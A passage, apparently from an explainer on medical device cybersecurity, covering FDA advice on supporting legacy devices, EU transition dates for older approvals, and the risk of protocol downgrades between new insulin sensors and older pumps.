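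The guidance advises manufacturers to keep assessing every version in use, including products they no longer sell. It also advises them to say in advance when security support will end and to explain that the risk will grow afterwards. Telling patients about a risk is useful only if they can do something about it. A hospital can move an old monitor to a separate network, but someone who wears an old pump, like the owners of the recalled Medtronic models, can usually only stop using it or accept the risk.

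In Europe, old and new rules also overlap. Many devices approved under the EU's earlier directives can stay on sale until the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on their risk class, if their makers meet certain conditions.

Sensors and pumps are also replaced at very different rates. A manufacturer that improves its disposable sensors could have the new version on most wearers within months, while their pumps may last for years. If the new sensor has to work with old pumps, it may need to keep supporting their weaker protocol, which an attacker could try to force newer pumps to use too. The FDA advises against allowing such downgrades unless they are absolutely necessary for safety, and recommends logging each one. That exception could be hard to avoid for insulin systems, because refusing the old protocol would leave some patients without automated dosing until they could get a new pump.
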